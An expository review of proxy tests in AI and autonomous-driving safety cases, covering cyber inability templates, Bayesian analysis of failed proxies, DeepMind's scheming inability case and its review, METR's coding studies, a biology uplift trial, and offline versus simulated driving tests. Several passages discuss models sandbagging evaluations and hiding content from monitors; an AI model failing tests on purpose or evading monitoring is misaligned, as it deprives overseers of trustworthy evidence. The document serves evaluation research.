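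A developer cannot test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer also has to decide whether to let the model work alone, have an evaluator give it hints, or ask people to attempt the challenges with the model's help. Testing people shows most directly how much the model helps a novice, but it is expensive, and it can miss the risk from an attacker who builds an automated agent that outperforms him.

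The proxy tasks cover only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the template relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case and a plan to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could occur before anyone responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument for why it is sufficient.

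### When a capable model fails the proxy

The test result supports the claim only if a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the attack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. This is stricter than correlation, which Goemans and colleagues use to define a proxy task. Proxy scores could closely track hacking ability across most models even if a few models capable of the attack failed the proxy tasks. Those exceptions would hardly affect a ranking of models, but a safety case based on the scores would wrongly clear them.

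A model that fails a proxy task might still be able to cause the harm by another route. It could, for example, be poor at finding flaws in software but good at writing emails that persuade an operator to reveal a password. The template treats such emails as a separate risk model, so a developer who thinks of them can test for them. Barnett and Thiergart consider it feasible to identify the routes that people misusing a model might take, as long as the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify assuming the same for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human has considered.

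The threshold might also be too high. Suppose the apprentices in the developer's study come from an unusually good course and solve 60% of the challenges, while typical apprentices solve 40%. A model that solves 50% would then pass as safe although it outperforms a typical apprentice. Goemans and colleagues warn that study participants may have different motives and constraints from real attackers, and that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does poorly on.

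Weak elicitation is a third cause. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) to get a model to perform as well as it can. When the attacker in the risk model is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving their methods until further effort yields little. Even then, a state could fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a threshold conservative enough that somewhat better performance after release would still not be dangerous.

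Finally, a model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, since a model trained directly on correct solutions would find it hard to keep hiding its ability. But fine-tuning can itself fail, for instance if the example solutions don't suit the way the model works. (A later section covers models that recognise when someone is testing them.)

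### How much a failed proxy shows

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that assigning probabilities might be an improvement. For the step from proxy to harm, this takes only Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model is capable of the harm, and let m be the probability that a capable model fails the proxy. If incapable models always fail, the probability that a model is capable even though it failed is:

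P(capable | failed) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are capable of the harm, so π is 10%. If capable models fail the proxy 5% of the time, 5 of the 100 fail, along with all 900 incapable models. A model that failed therefore has a 5 in 905 chance of being capable, or about 0.6%. If capable models fail 40% of the time, the chance is 40 in 940, or about 4%. A failed test looks the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is nearly eight times as high in the second.

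| Probability that the model is capable, before the test | After a failed proxy, if capable models fail 5% of the time | After a failed proxy, if capable models fail 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 28.6% |

The lower rows matter because developers keep making models more capable. A proxy that was good enough for one generation gives less assurance for the next, even if the new model also fails it and the proxy is no worse at detecting capable models.

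A developer might try to reduce the remaining risk with a second set of tasks. If the second set also missed 40% of capable models, independently of the first, only 16 of the 100 capable models would fail both, and the remaining risk would fall to 16 in 916, or 1.7%. But suppose that both sets give the model one hour per task, and that the capable models that fail are those that need a day. The same 40 models then fail both sets, and the risk stays at 4.3% however many tasks the second set contains.

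The hardest number to obtain is m. Estimating it directly would require models known to be capable of the harm. By the formula in the first section, 59 such models would all have to pass the proxy to show with 95% confidence that capable models fail it at most 5% of the time. No evaluator has 59 models known to be able to attack a power grid, and a developer would not make an inability argument for a model known to have that ability.

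Evaluators can partly make up for this by studying harmless tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes describing tasks along shared dimensions, so that researchers can calculate how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would first have to predict performance on similar tasks that are safe to run, for instance with an R² above 0.25 on new data. Researchers would then extend the result to the dangerous task. That threshold is low for a safety claim, because an R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Extending the result to the dangerous task also depends on the similarity measure capturing what matters.

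### DeepMind's case against scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for scheming, a harm that is harder to define. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the case's argument into two parts. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it does poorly on proxy tasks for each.

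The first part relies on an analogy with employees. Companies supervise their staff, and DeepMind argued that this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If a company supervises an AI model as closely, the model would need to be about as skilled as those people to succeed. This is a sensible way to set a threshold for a harm that has never occurred, and it means the developer doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to do.

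Some of the tests are also quite close to the behaviour in question. In one, the model has to notice an opportunity for sabotage, take it and remove the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system does not detect it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both, as one would expect of a model that cannot scheme effectively. DeepMind released the tests and listed many of the argument's weaknesses, including that the tests might be too hard or too specific, the elicitation too weak, and the human comparison groups too small. Capable models often fail a test that is too hard, as in the 40% case in the example above.

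### The external review

The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with limited contact with DeepMind. They praised the case's clarity and openness, then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This was meant to counter the developer's natural bias towards its own conclusion.

They first looked for severe harms that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary supervision.

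These examples are limited evidence because both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They still show that the headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the argument for it. They also suggest that a model might not need exceptional stealth if it could make sabotage look like an ordinary mistake.

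The reviewers then asked how strongly each test result supported the claim. They compared how likely the result was if the model lacked the ability with how likely it was if the model had it, as Bayes' rule does. They did not publish numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does poorly on these particular tests, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

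The overlap was worst in the tests of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven tasks required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file before it could finish, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model whose awareness took some other form could fail all nine for the same reason. On stealth, the reviewers considered only two of the five tests strong evidence. A model could fail a third because it was bad at long-term planning rather than at hiding. In a fourth, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which the reviewers considered weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

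The reviewers also criticised the word "or" in the second part of the argument. Suppose a dangerous model has both abilities, and each set of tests has an independent 20% chance of missing the ability it measures. The model has a 36% chance of failing at least one set, but only a 4% chance of failing both. A developer who accepts either failure as proof of safety is therefore nine times as likely to clear the dangerous model as one who requires both. The reviewers recommended requiring both, partly because they thought a model with only one of the abilities could still cause harm.

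#### The counter-case on evaluations

The review includes three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first concerns the use of evaluations and combines six objections, any one of which the reviewers consider sufficient if it is strong enough:

- DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging.
- The situational-awareness tests covered too little.
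- The stealth tests were fewer and less independent than they appeared.
- Testing a system from the outside cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries require, on the order of one in a billion.
- The tests measured what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked awareness from one that had it and did not act on it.
- DeepMind gave no argument that behavioural tests alone were enough for a claim of this kind.

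The objections about coverage seem the most damaging because they arise from the tests themselves, and DeepMind could answer them only with different tests or a narrower claim. The sandbagging objection reveals a circularity, because a model would need to know something about its situation to deliberately fail a test of situational awareness. The results are therefore reliable only if the model lacks much of what the tests are supposed to rule out. Almost no safety case for a current AI model could meet the one-in-a-billion standard, since by the rule of three it would require about 3 billion trials without a failure.

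The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They described the gaps as typical of the field. For a research paper, the main lesson is that the tests support a narrower claim than the headline does. The gaps would be more serious if a developer relied on the same evidence to skip other safeguards.

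### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose, as a general rule, that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and that independent experts review the justifications. For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that the evaluators considered all relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the elicitation was adequate. For forecasts about future models, they add others, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop before the dangerous ability develops.

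DeepMind declared many of its assumptions, but the reviewers mainly noted a lack of justification. DeepMind said that its case would hold in the near future despite the weaknesses it listed, but it did not estimate how much risk those weaknesses left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

People disagree about what should happen when a developer cannot justify an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if the justification is inadequate, and for high-risk systems they would require that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own. Applying the rule strictly could therefore stop work on harmless models. Supporters can reply that nobody knows which models are harmless, and that the rule makes developers, who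 have the most information, responsible for finding out. Someone who rejects the halt could still accept the proposal's weaker claim that, without these justifications, a model's failure on a test shows only that it failed that test.

Feakins and colleagues think that even well-justified tests would be too narrow a basis for a safety case. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. The AI safety cases they criticise tend to infer safety from a developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. To support a claim that a model cannot cause a harm, a developer might also show that it removed dangerous material from the training data. This evidence lowers the prior probability that the model is capable, so the conclusion that it is incapable is more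 convincing if it then fails a proxy task.

### Code that passes its tests

For coding, researchers have compared automated proxies directly with a broader judgement of the same work. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model real issues from open-source projects and runs tests to check whether its changes fix them. A project's maintainers would also have to approve such a change before it became part of the project's code.

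*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a small comparison between automated test results and human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or formatting.

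METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, which shows how much such judgements vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the automated score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

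METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

For an inability argument, the more important error is the opposite one, where the automated tests reject a change that a maintainer would accept. METR had maintainers review 31 rejected changes covering 27 issues, and they found a valid change for only one issue, or 3.7%. This is the share of failures that were actually successes, so it corresponds to the remaining risk in the Bayesian example (the 0.6% or 4%). With only 27 issues, the true share could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. SWE-bench Verified was also screened to remove tests that would reject valid solutions, so the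 share may well be higher on other benchmarks.

Whether a generous proxy, one that accepts too much, is safe depends on the claim. If a developer wants to show that a model cannot write working attack code, such a test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But if the software company from the first section wants to show that its agent's repairs won't break customers' servers, the same test gives false reassurance. In METR's study, some changes that passed the automated tests did not fix the issue, and others broke unrelated code.

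### Why errors should lean towards alarm

A developer can design a proxy to be more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a capable model. The developer can use easier tasks than the real attack requires, set a lower threshold, or give the model more help than an attacker would have. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose only 1% of capable models fail an easier proxy, but 30% of incapable ones pass it. One capable model and 630 incapable ones then fail, so the chance that a failing model is capable is about 0.2%, compared with 4.3% for the hard proxy that 40% of capable models fail.

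The proxy task produces 270 false alarms, one for every incapable model that passes, but the developer can correct these with a broader test. Vaccaro and colleagues also want experiments with people to err towards false alarms, because overlooking a model that makes a catastrophe possible is worse. They recommend larger samples than usual and warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks.

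This approach works only while models fail the easy tasks. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder proxy or a broader measurement to argue that the model cannot cause the harm. This is roughly what has happened in biology, where the best models now outperform experts on several written benchmarks.

### A laboratory trial

Written benchmarks may not show whether a model can help someone do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such help, with 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and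 OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

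The effect was far larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of biology benchmarks. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. With the models' help, novices often came close to experts or outperformed them.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The benchmarks may leave out practical skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The novices may also have failed to use the models effectively. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check. If poor use was the main reason, a more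 skilled user could gain more from the models than the novices did.

In this comparison, the benchmarks overstated the risk, which is the better direction of error for a safety claim. But the trial cannot show that a low benchmark score would be reassuring, because it included only models that scored well, and the inability argument depends on models that score badly. Testing that argument would require a trial of whether novices gain anything from low-scoring models.

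The trial provides some evidence about expert opinion, which the cyber template allows developers to use to support their proxy tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, as was the predicted difference between the groups.

### Why an inconclusive result does not show safety

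Very few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could not reliably detect a difference between the groups and does not show that AI failed to help novices. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI access had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

A non-significant result was therefore likely whether or not the models helped. The trial would produce one 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should lower their belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. By a standard approximation, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 550 people in each group, seven times as many as this one had.

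To support a safety claim, researchers have to show that any effect is smaller than one that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide before the trial how large an increase would be dangerous, then check whether the results exclude an increase of that size. Their example of a dangerous increase is a fivefold improvement in performance. The upper limit of 2.62 in the biology trial would exclude a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. A developer citing the trial would therefore have to explain why a doubling is acceptable, and choosing the threshold after seeing the result would undermine that explanation.

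The results of even a larger trial with the same design would apply only to similar users and models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most capable models, or what novices could do with better tools built around the models.

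## Component tests and simulation in place of tests of the whole system

The software company from the first section tested its monitor on commands from old logs and its agent on a copy of a server. Researchers who study automated driving use the same two kinds of proxy, and in several studies they also ran the broader test on the same cases. These comparisons show how often the proxy's result matched the broader test's.

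An offline test runs a component on recorded or fixed inputs. In an online test, the component's outputs change the inputs it receives next. Driving researchers also call these open-loop and closed-loop tests. For a neural network that steers a car, an offline test typically feeds the network a video of a human driver's trip and compares its steering angles with the driver's. In an online test, the network steers the car, usually in a simulator.

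### How a small steering error grows or cancels

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the offline test leaves out the effect of the network's steering on the next image, because the video is already recorded. In an online test, the camera turns with the car, and the next image shows the road from the new direction. The network then has to respond to a view that its own steering error has changed.

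A simplified model shows why this matters. Let y be the car's distance from the centre of the lane. At each step, the network's steering error moves the car sideways by e, and the network also corrects a fraction k of the distance it has already drifted:

y_next = y + e − k·y

Suppose e is 5 cm. If the network corrects a tenth of the drift at each step (k = 0.1), the correction balances the error when the car is 50 cm off centre, and the car stays there. If the network corrects nothing (k = 0), the car is 1.5 m off centre after 30 steps. If unfamiliar views make the network steer further away (k = −0.05), the car reaches 1.5 m in 19 steps.

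An offline test would give all three networks the same score. The human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so y is close to zero in every recorded image. The test therefore measures e but reveals almost nothing about k. The usual score also ignores the direction of errors. A network that alternates between errors of 1° to the left and 1° to the right gets the same score as one that always errs by 1° to the right, but only the second steadily leaves its lane.

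### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They used three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public self-driving challenge organised by Udacity. The challenge supplied 33,808 images for training and 5,614 for testing, taken from two dashboard videos. For the online tests, the researchers connected each network to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator.

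They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones by matching 92 simulated sequences with stretches of the real video that required similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average steering error on the two versions differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of pairs, and in the rest Chauffeur always did worse on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's failures in the main experiment may therefore be due to the simulator.

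The main experiment used 90 scenarios that varied 32 features, such as the weather and the shape of the road. In each scenario, a network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and passed online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The researchers chose 2.5° to match that distance. A car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If its direction is off by 2.5°, it ends up 22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 m to one side.

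| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

The offline and online verdicts agreed in 54% of scenarios for Autumn, 37% for Chauffeur and 40% for Komanda. In nearly all the disagreements, the offline test passed a network that failed online. The offline test missed 150 of the 224 online failures, or two-thirds. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. At 30 km/h, a constant error of 1° in the car's direction would take it that far in about 10 seconds.

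The 2.5° limit is probably too generous, since it allows errors only 2.7 seconds to build up. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts, but that the two tests still often disagree and the offline test still gives more optimistic results.

Large offline errors led to safety violations in 74 of the 76 cases in the paper's table, although the abstract states that they always did. In the other two cases, the car came within 5 cm of the online limit, and the researchers think it would have crossed the limit on a longer road.

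### Rejecting a system and clearing it

In these scenarios, a developer could have rejected a network because of a large offline error, but could not have cleared one because of a small error. The networks failed online in 83% of the 270 trials. The rate was 97% when the network had failed offline and still 77% when it had passed, so a pass was very weak evidence of safety. In the formula from the previous section, the offline test would have an m of 67%, meaning that it passes two-thirds of the cases it should catch.

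The reliability of the alarms depends partly on how hard the scenarios are. The networks had trained on sunny footage, and the researchers also tested them in rain, snow and fog, so failures were common and an alarm was likely to be right. If only 100 of 10,000 scenarios were unsafe, and the offline test caught 33% of unsafe scenarios and raised false alarms in 2 of every 46 safe ones (4%), the same rates as in the experiment, it would flag about 33 unsafe scenarios and 430 safe ones. Only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

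For a mature system that rarely fails, a large offline error is a reason to run the online test in the same scenario, and the developer can reject the release if the online test confirms a violation. Passing offline tests does not rule out violations unless the developer can also show that errors do not build up once the component's outputs affect its later inputs, and offline tests provide no evidence for that.

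Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline tests to be enough for a network that only warns the driver. Its output does not steer the car, so its errors cannot accumulate. They did not test this, and a driver who responds to the warnings would still change what the camera sees. The software company's monitor would be similar if it only wrote a report after each session. But it blocks commands, and the agent then decides what to try next, so the test on old logs is an offline test of a component that will work online.

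### Searching for situations where offline tests are enough

Even a proxy that is often wrong could replace some tests if developers knew when to trust it. To find out when they could, Ul Haq and colleagues used an algorithm to pick out the scenario features most closely related to disagreement between the tests. Another algorithm turned these features into rules, such as "if the road is curved, the tests disagree". They then ran more simulations for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. In total, they simulated more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours.

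The most accurate rule for predicting agreement was right 71% of the time, and it applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement beside them. A developer who skipped online tests there would expect the tests to disagree 29% of the time. Agreement also includes cases where both tests show the network is unsafe, which don't help a developer who wants evidence that it is safe. On curved roads, for example, Chauffeur steered so badly that both tests often revealed the problem.

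The most accurate rule was that Autumn's offline and online verdicts differ on curved roads, which held 95% of the time. A developer could use this rule to see where online testing is most needed, but not to choose tests to skip. The rules also differed between networks. Komanda's involved rain and buildings, probably because Komanda uses the whole camera image, while the other two networks crop out the upper half. A new network would therefore need its own search for rules, which would consist largely of online tests.

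These results come from three networks and one simulator, so a reliable rule could still exist for other systems. But a developer who wants to rely on offline tests would have to find one.

### Offline scores for current driving models

The Udacity networks date from 2016 and controlled only the steering. Current end-to-end models take in sensor data and plan a path several seconds ahead. Studies of these models confirm that good offline scores are not enough to justify approving a system. Whether bad scores are enough to justify rejecting one depends on what the offline test measures.

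The traditional measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published displacement errors for seven models with their scores in online simulation. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher score. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives −0.14. With only seven models, neither figure shows a reliable relationship.

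UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven, at 0.73, but the second-worst driving score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had a higher error, 0.92, and the best driving score (65.9). A developer who rejected models for high displacement error could have rejected the one that drove best. This differs from the Udacity result, where large errors nearly always meant driving problems. Staying in a lane usually leaves little choice of steering angle, but a car in traffic can often pass an obstacle on either side or wait behind it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that offline measures often penalise such valid alternatives.

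Very large errors may still be a warning. The model with by far the highest displacement error in Wang and colleagues' table also drove worst. *DriveE2E* (2025) found the same in a comparison of five models on scenarios more varied than those in the standard recordings. But UniAD and another model, VAD, did not follow the pattern there either, and the paper concludes that online testing remains essential.

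A low displacement error can also be falsely reassuring. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small network, given only the car's own speed and acceleration and no data about the road, matched the best offline results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives.

#### Offline tests that score safety

NAVSIM, a newer offline benchmark, checks what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. It combines five measures:

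score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The rest of the score is multiplied by both, so a violation of either can reduce the score to zero. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

Wang and colleagues compared this score with the driving score on Bench2Drive, an online benchmark of 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight models with results on both benchmarks, a big improvement on displacement error. However, the correlation shows only that NAVSIM ranks different models in roughly the right order (the cross-system level in Schultzberg's scheme, described earlier). It does not show that a high-scoring model is safe, or that a small gain on NAVSIM predicts a gain on Bench2Drive.

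The collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so their scores barely differed. But the driving score also depends on route completion, so the low correlation does not mean that simulated collisions offline fail to predict collisions online. Testing that would require separate collision counts for each model.

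The model SafeDrive had the best offline results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but ranked fifth online. Wang and colleagues attribute its online rank to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they also say that the scoring rules they used for these eight models count slow driving separately from the driving score.

They also cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between offline error and online failures as models of one design grew with more data and computing power. This suggests that a developer might be able to calibrate an offline test for successive versions of one model. The relationship did not hold across different designs, which resembles the problem Schultzberg warns about in pooling prompt edits with model swaps.

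*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes offline scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how errors accumulate or how well a car recovers from them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends that developers report at least one result from real recordings and one from a simulation in which other road users react. Recordings contain real sensor data, which the simulation lacks, so the two tests have different weaknesses.

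### A small car and its virtual twin

The online tests described so far took place in simulators, so they are themselves proxies for physical driving. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared simulated and physical driving for a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre indoor track. The car's open-source software came with a simulator and a virtual model of the car, and the researchers added a virtual copy of the room and track, using a high-resolution photograph of the real track.

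Stocco and colleagues used three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. For each, they trained one network on images from the simulator and another on images from the physical track. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the road. Steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the cars' positions on the road did. The physical cars drove less smoothly and corrected their course more often. The researchers suggest that camera noise and mechanical delays caused this. If they had compared only steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

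They then distorted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of intensity. This gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical tests. The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58% of pairs, worse on the physical track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The simulator would look more accurate than it was if judged only by the total number of failures, which was similar at 197 in simulation and 206 on the track. But the car left the road for good 191 times on the track, compared with 152 in simulation.

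Adversarial attacks, which add a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way, had the opposite result. None of the 36 pairs was worse on the physical track, and 16 were worse in simulation. Chauffeur completed all 12 of its physical tests under attack but only 4 of its simulated ones. The simulator therefore underestimated the effect of image distortions and overestimated the effect of attacks, so a developer could not correct its results with a single safety margin.

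An important limitation of the study is that each physical network was trained on different data from its virtual counterpart. Each pair therefore compares two networks of the same design rather than one network in two settings. Some of the differences may come from training, so a developer who tested one finished network in both settings might find a smaller gap. The gap could instead be larger for a full-size car in traffic, since the study's car drove no faster than about 5 km/h on a track with no other vehicles.

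### Using simulation to choose physical tests

Stocco and colleagues also tried to reduce physical testing by using more than the simulator's pass/fail result. In the 86 cases where the simulated car completed the track, the physical car failed 25 times, including 21 severe failures in which it left the road and did not return.

The researchers measured the network's uncertainty during each simulated run by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering angle varied. They selected only the cases with uncertainty above the median for physical testing. This selection skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests (51%) and still found 21 of the 25 failures. A random selection of the same size would have found about 12.

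It missed four severe failures, which the paper reports as 5%, a share of all 86 cases. Those four are 19% of the 21 severe failures and 9% of the 44 skipped tests. The last figure matters most to a developer who wants to skip tests, because it means that the car would have gone off the road in one in eleven of the cases they accepted without a physical test.

The researchers also tried selecting tests by the car's position on the road, which did not work. Since they settled on uncertainty after seeing the results, the savings need confirmation on new tests. The method is most useful for deciding which physical tests to run first. If a developer ran the remaining tests later, the four missed failures would only be delayed discoveries. (A later section deals with combining simulated and physical results to estimate a failure rate.)

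### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Apollo. The researchers built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and continues. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

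They simulated 1,294 versions and called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so at that distance a pedestrian directly ahead would be centred only 0.4 m from the bumper. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven versions for the track, where a dummy on a moving platform played the pedestrian, and ran most of them several times.

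| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs that simulation predicted would be unsafe were unsafe on the track (62.5%), and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe or marginally safe, 14 were safe (93.3%). Simulation was clearly useful for finding failures. If unsafe runs were as rare on the track as in simulation, eight randomly chosen runs would probably all have been safe. Choosing runs well matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

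The result gives much weaker support for skipping track tests. If the 15 runs were independent, one failure would mean the true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Even that is optimistic, because the runs repeated only five versions. All five runs of clearly safe versions went well, but this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

In the one case of false reassurance, the car and pedestrian stayed 5.85 m apart in simulation but came within 1.94 m of each other in one track run. Only one of the seven versions had a larger distance in simulation, so the distance alone was no reason to expect a failure. Fremont and colleagues had called this version marginal because slightly different timings led to failures in simulation. A developer may therefore learn more from how small changes to the scenario affect the result than from the safety margin in a single run, although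 one case is little evidence for this.

#### Why the track and the simulator differed

Track results also varied from run to run. In five runs of one version, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. A single track run is therefore an unreliable check on a simulator.

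To separate these timing errors from errors in the simulator, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position data and re-simulated each five times, using the timings achieved on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest mismatch between two paths in position or timing. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from each other by about 1 to 4. Anyone estimating the uncertainty about the track result from repeated simulations would therefore have underestimated it. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was accurate enough to produce similar behaviour, but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

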